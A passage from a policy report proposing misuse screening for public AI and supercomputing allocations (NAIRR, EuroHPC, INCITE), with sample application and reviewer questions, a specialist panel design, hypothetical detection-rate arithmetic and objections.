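The House Science Committee approved the bill 29 to 0. LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) dates the vote to 25 June 2026. The committee said its substitute text made "conforming and technical changes", which suggests that the clause survived.

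The Senate's version, the *CREATE AI Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), has no such clause. Four senators from both parties introduced it in April 2026. It requires an application process but doesn't specify what the process should examine. Like the House bill, it excludes people who work for certain foreign governments and requires NAIRR to follow a 2021 presidential memorandum on research security. It would also encourage researchers to open-source the software they develop with NAIRR's resources, with no exception for software that could be dangerous.

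NSF has meanwhile gone ahead without a law. *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), its call for an organisation to run NAIRR's operations centre, makes the centre responsible for security requirements for users, partners and machines, but does not list misuse of results among its tasks. However, the centre must submit a plan for handling allocations within 12 months of its award, by some time in 2027. That plan is probably the best place to propose a misuse question for NAIRR's review, because it does not depend on Congress.

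### A proposal for EuroHPC

The most direct proposal for merit review is in *Compute for Good*, which Bas and Acelas (2024) wrote for the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, an organisation that develops policies on global risks for Spanish-speaking countries. They want the experts who evaluate EuroHPC's AI proposals to check that each project complies with the EU's AI Act, has a positive overall impact, and carries no "unacceptable risks". They single out cybersecurity and biotechnology. For riskier projects, they suggest that EuroHPC record the research group and a broad description of its use of the computer time, adapting the "know your customer" checks that banks make.

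Bas and Acelas give this idea only a paragraph, and they don't define unacceptable risk or explain how experts should score it. EuroHPC's experts already give a single mark for innovation and impact. If they also had to deduct points from that mark for danger, a project with great benefits and a serious hazard might get the same mark as a harmless one with few benefits.

They also recommend that EuroHPC reduce its minimum request for AI projects to around 200 node-hours, which would make screening harder. The lowest minimum when they wrote was 7,000, so the same computer time could go to 35 times as many projects, and someone would have to vet them all. To handle the extra work, they suggest that EuroHPC recruit more experts and that each of its AI centres specialise in certain fields. Specialisation would also help with screening for misuse, since a centre that handled most of the biology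 projects could afford to employ a biosecurity specialist.

### A question to applicants

The simplest check is a question on the application form. INCITE changes its form often enough for this to be routine. Berrill and colleagues list new questions for 2027 about unusual services, such as real-time computing, and about the training events that a team has attended. A question about misuse could read:

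> Could someone outside your team readily use this project's results, data, software or trained models to cause serious harm to many people or to essential services? Answer "no", "possibly" or "yes". Answer "possibly" or "yes" if, for example, the project could show how to make a pathogen or toxin more dangerous, design highly toxic chemicals, find unknown flaws in software that people rely on, or produce an AI model that can do any of these. A military application or the need for an export licence is not in itself a reason to answer "yes". If you answered "possibly" or "yes", name the output that concerns you. Say in up to 150 words what you will do to limit the risk, and when. Do not explain how someone could carry out the misuse. Declaring a risk will not lower your score.

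Staff would check that the applicant had answered the dual-use question. They would send any "possibly" or "yes" to the programme manager but not to the scientific reviewers, who should form their own view. The manager would decide whether the team's plan was enough or a specialist should review it. For a tool that finds flaws in the software of electricity substations, a promise to warn the manufacturers three months before release might be enough.

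INCITE could enter that promise in the project's milestone table, so the team would have to report on it every quarter. The team should also answer the question again at each renewal and whenever it changes the data it trains on, its plans for releasing a model, or the organism it studies, such as by switching from a mild virus to a lethal one.

Of the four designs, only this one could work on the quick routes, where nobody reviews the science. Teams that answered "no" would get their time as fast as they do now, while teams that answered "possibly" or "yes" would wait for a specialist.

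The question relies on applicants to foresee misuse and answer honestly. Horizon 2020 applicants had a detailed checklist and still missed more than half of the ethics issues that experts found. A dishonest applicant would answer "no", though a false answer would at least give the centre clear grounds for closing the account.

### A flag on the reviewer's form

Reviewers may see what the applicant missed. Their form could include a question such as:

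> Could someone readily misuse this project's results to cause serious harm? Answer "no" or "yes". If you are unsure, answer "yes". Your answer will not affect the rating, and the applicants will not see it. If you answer "yes", give the page that concerns you, but do not describe the misuse. A member of staff will call you.

At INCITE, the three reviewers assigned to a proposal would each answer the dual-use question before the panel met, so that a confident colleague could not talk a reviewer out of raising a concern. A single "yes" would be enough for a referral. The programme manager would telephone the reviewer, write a short note and pass the proposal to a specialist, while the panel went on rating the science. INCITE would have to store the answers apart from the panel's report, because it sends that report to applicants. AIRR would need a new box on its form, because UKRI ignores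 reviewers' notes in the existing private one.

A yes-or-no answer suits a dual-use check better than a score because averaging scores can hide one reviewer's concern. A yes-or-no answer also spares the reviewer from writing a full case against a colleague's project.

The flag can't give reviewers knowledge they lack, but Greene and colleagues' results with students suggest that a plain question would help non-specialists too.

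### A specialist panel for flagged proposals

Someone would have to sort the flagged proposals. This could be a small panel that includes a virologist with biosecurity experience, a toxicologist, a security researcher and someone who evaluates AI models. They would sign the same confidentiality and conflict-of-interest forms as other reviewers, and two or three of them would read each proposal. They would ask what the project adds to published knowledge, who could use the new knowledge, and whether a change to the plan would reduce the danger without ruining the science.

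The panel would then talk to the applicants, which AIRR's reviewers can't do. One conversation might establish that the team plans to use a weakened virus, or that it has not thought about who will be able to download its model. The panel would recommend approval, approval with conditions, or refusal. The awards committee would make the decision and give a reason, and the team could appeal. INCITE could enforce the conditions by withholding a team's accounts until the team agreed to them, much as the Stanford review that Bernstein and colleagues describe withholds grants.

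INCITE's calendar leaves time for this. Specialists could start checking applicants' declarations in June and reviewers' flags as they come in. They could finish most cases by November, when INCITE notifies applicants, and agree on conditions with the winners before the awards begin.

INCITE could send the panel only the flagged proposals that it wanted to fund. At the 2026 round's success rate, this would roughly halve the panel's reading. But the panel would start later, and a team INCITE had turned down could take the same project to a centre's director without any specialist having seen it.

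### Reliance on an institution or funder

The programme could also rely on another body's assessment. Applicants would state on the form whether a university committee or funder had assessed the project for misuse and, if so, which one and when. Staff would confirm this with that body and check that it had considered the planned calculation, not just the wider project. If it had, the programme would accept its conclusion and any conditions. If nobody had assessed the calculation, the applicant would have to find a body that would, or the programme would send the proposal to its own specialists. The assessing body would also agree to tell the programme if its view changed.

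The NAIRR Task Force made a proposal that would have a similar effect, though for other reasons. Under one of its two routes to computing time, a federal agency could award computing credits together with a research grant. An agency that knew the field, and had perhaps already examined the project for misuse, would then decide on both.

An institution's committee may know things that a computing programme can't, such as that a laboratory in the same building plans to make the proteins the team designs. The review bodies that the 2026 US policy requires will also give many universities somewhere to send a biologist's question.

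However, those bodies will have no duty to stop purely computational work, and AI research may have no review body at all. Ho and colleagues point out that the boards that protect human subjects often have no say over AI research, because it uses public or anonymised data. Princeton CITP's remarks to the NAIRR task force, *How the National AI Research Resource can steward the datasets it hosts*, describe the ethical review of AI research as a "patchwork" and call a single dominant model unlikely in the foreseeable future. A start-up may have no committee. If a programme accepted whatever review an applicant had, it would examine some teams twice and others not at all.

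The Princeton remarks include a useful idea for after an award is made. If NAIRR made its rules for each machine and dataset easy to find, conference reviewers could check whether a paper complied with them. Reviewers could also check compliance with conditions on releasing a model, if the programme published those conditions.

### The arithmetic for 142 proposals

How well these checks would work depends on numbers that nobody has measured, so the rates below are hypothetical. Suppose that one of the 142 proposals in an INCITE round is hazardous, and that reviewers flag half of all hazardous projects and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones. They would then refer about seven harmless projects (0.05 × 141) and have an even chance of referring the hazardous one. On average, only about one in 15 referred projects would be hazardous.

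A good but imperfect panel of specialists might clear 90% of the harmless projects it reads and recognise 80% of the hazardous ones. It would leave an average of 0.7 harmless projects under suspicion instead of seven. But the chance of catching the hazardous project would fall from 50% to 40%, because the specialists might wrongly clear it and would never see it if the reviewers had missed it.

| Hazardous projects that reviewers flag | Harmless projects that reviewers flag | Harmless projects referred | Harmless projects left after specialists | Chance of catching the hazardous one after both stages |
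|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 1.4 | 0.1 | 40% |
| 50% | 5% | 7 | 0.7 | 40% |
| 80% | 5% | 7 | 0.7 | 64% |
| 80% | 20% | 28 | 2.8 | 64% |
| 95% | 50% | 71 | 7.1 | 76% |

A second stage therefore helps mainly by letting first-stage reviewers flag more projects. A programme could hardly let them flag a fifth of all harmless projects without specialists to check the results. With that check, 28 harmless teams might have to answer a few questions, and about three would face undeserved conditions or refusals. This is why the sample form tells unsure reviewers to answer "yes".

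The share of hazardous projects that a check catches depends heavily on how reviewers' answers are combined. If three reviewers judge independently and one "yes" is enough to flag a project, each needs to recognise only 21% of hazardous projects for the three together to flag half. If the programme required two of the three to agree, the same reviewers would flag just 11%. False alarms would also almost disappear, so the programme might conclude that its check was working well.

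Hazardous projects may also be much rarer than one a year. If INCITE received only one in ten years, the reviewers in the original example would refer about 71 harmless projects over that decade and have only an even chance of flagging the hazardous one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the project could do. If three specialists each spent two hours on every referral, they would spend about 430 hours in total over the decade. That is very little time for a chance to prevent a serious outbreak, but a lot if the worst case is a few broken websites.

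A specialist could catch some of what reviewers miss by reading the one-page executive summary in every INCITE proposal. At 15 minutes each, 142 summaries would take about 36 hours. The summaries would not reveal every hazard, but this check would not rely on a physicist to notice a dangerous protein.

A programme could also measure its own rates by giving reviewers invented proposals. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022) describes six mock proposals in AI and data science that the institute developed with the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute to train people in research ethics. An expert workshop found them useful for that purpose. Six would be too few for measurement, because if reviewers caught three, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 88%. If they caught ten of 20, the range would narrow to between 27% and 73%, which is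 still wide but would rule out a catch rate near 100%.

### Objections to a check

Applicants would probably complain first about delay. This objection is weak at INCITE, because the specialists can work at the same time as the scientific panels. It is much stronger on routes that promise a decision within days, where the choice is between holding up the few teams that declare a risk and having no check at all. A start-up that wants to test a customer-service chatbot would answer "no" to the risk question and lose about a minute.

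A more serious worry is that a check would fall mostly on people who are trying to protect the public. Vaccine designers and security researchers study dangerous things for good reasons. False alarms among the 142 proposals would be concentrated in fields like theirs, since reviewers are unlikely to flag a simulation of distant galaxies. If 15 of the proposals were in biology or cybersecurity, and all seven false alarms were among them, nearly half of the harmless teams in those fields would have to explain themselves every year. Some might stop applying. Bas and Acelas themselves want EuroHPC to favour defensive technology, and the House bill would give priority to projects on AI safety and security, but a clumsy check could discourage that work.

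The best way to protect such teams is to make referrals routine and limit their consequences. A referral should not affect the project's rating and should normally end with a short conversation. Specialists should also consider what would happen if the defensive work did not go ahead. The programme should publish how many projects it refers and how many it refuses, by field, so that virologists can see whether it is treating them reasonably. These steps would not remove the burden entirely, and a programme that refers the same harmless vaccine group every year should change its instructions.

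Terms such as "serious harm" are arguably vague. Ho and colleagues' warning about political judgements also applies here, because an administration could stretch a loose definition to cover a field it disliked. NIH's suspensions of tuberculosis research in 2025 show how quickly a category can grow. Examples of what counts and what doesn't would help, as would specialists whom officials can't easily dismiss. Ho and colleagues wanted NAIRR's ethics staff to be independent of other agencies for this reason. Some vagueness will remain, since experts disagree about borderline projects even when they use the same guide, but it is more tolerable if the question leads to a conversation rather than straight to a refusal.

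Answers can also become routine. After a few years, applicants would copy a paragraph from a colleague's successful proposal and reviewers would tick "no" without thinking, much as NeurIPS's impact statement was reduced to a checklist. The sample question asks for a specific action and a date because these are harder to copy. Mock proposals would show whether reviewers were still paying attention. A programme could also have a specialist read a random tenth of the unflagged proposals each year. This would have only a one-in-ten chance of catching any particular missed hazard, but applicants and reviewers would know that someone might check a careless "no".

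Written answers about how people could misuse the newest research would be an attractive target for a spy or a thief, and many of INCITE's reviewers work abroad. Both sample forms therefore ask people not to describe the misuse, and leave the details to be discussed on a call. The specialists' notes should go into a separate system that few people can open. Public summaries need care too. The NAIRR Task Force wanted a public registry of each project's research questions and methods, and INCITE now asks applicants for a paragraph that it can turn into a factsheet. For a flagged project, the specialists should read that text before anyone publishes it, because a registry that marked certain projects as "hazardous" would help a malicious reader find them.

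The check is mainly for honest teams and would do almost nothing to stop a determined person from renting GPUs from a commercial cloud company instead. Honest teams have good reason to keep applying for public computing time, since few researchers would give up an INCITE award to avoid a 150-word answer. That reason is weaker for small requests, which a team could replace with a few hundred dollars of rented time. Avoiding the check would be harder if cloud companies adopted know-your-customer checks like those that Bas and Acelas want EuroHPC to consider.

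The last objection is that computing programmes are the wrong place for a check, because universities and grant funders know the researchers, see the whole project and can follow it into the laboratory. If one of these bodies has examined the calculation itself, the computing programme should accept its judgement and not repeat the review. Otherwise, the programme may be the only organisation that reads a detailed plan before the work starts. The form would identify these cases, and all other applicants would have only one extra question to answer.
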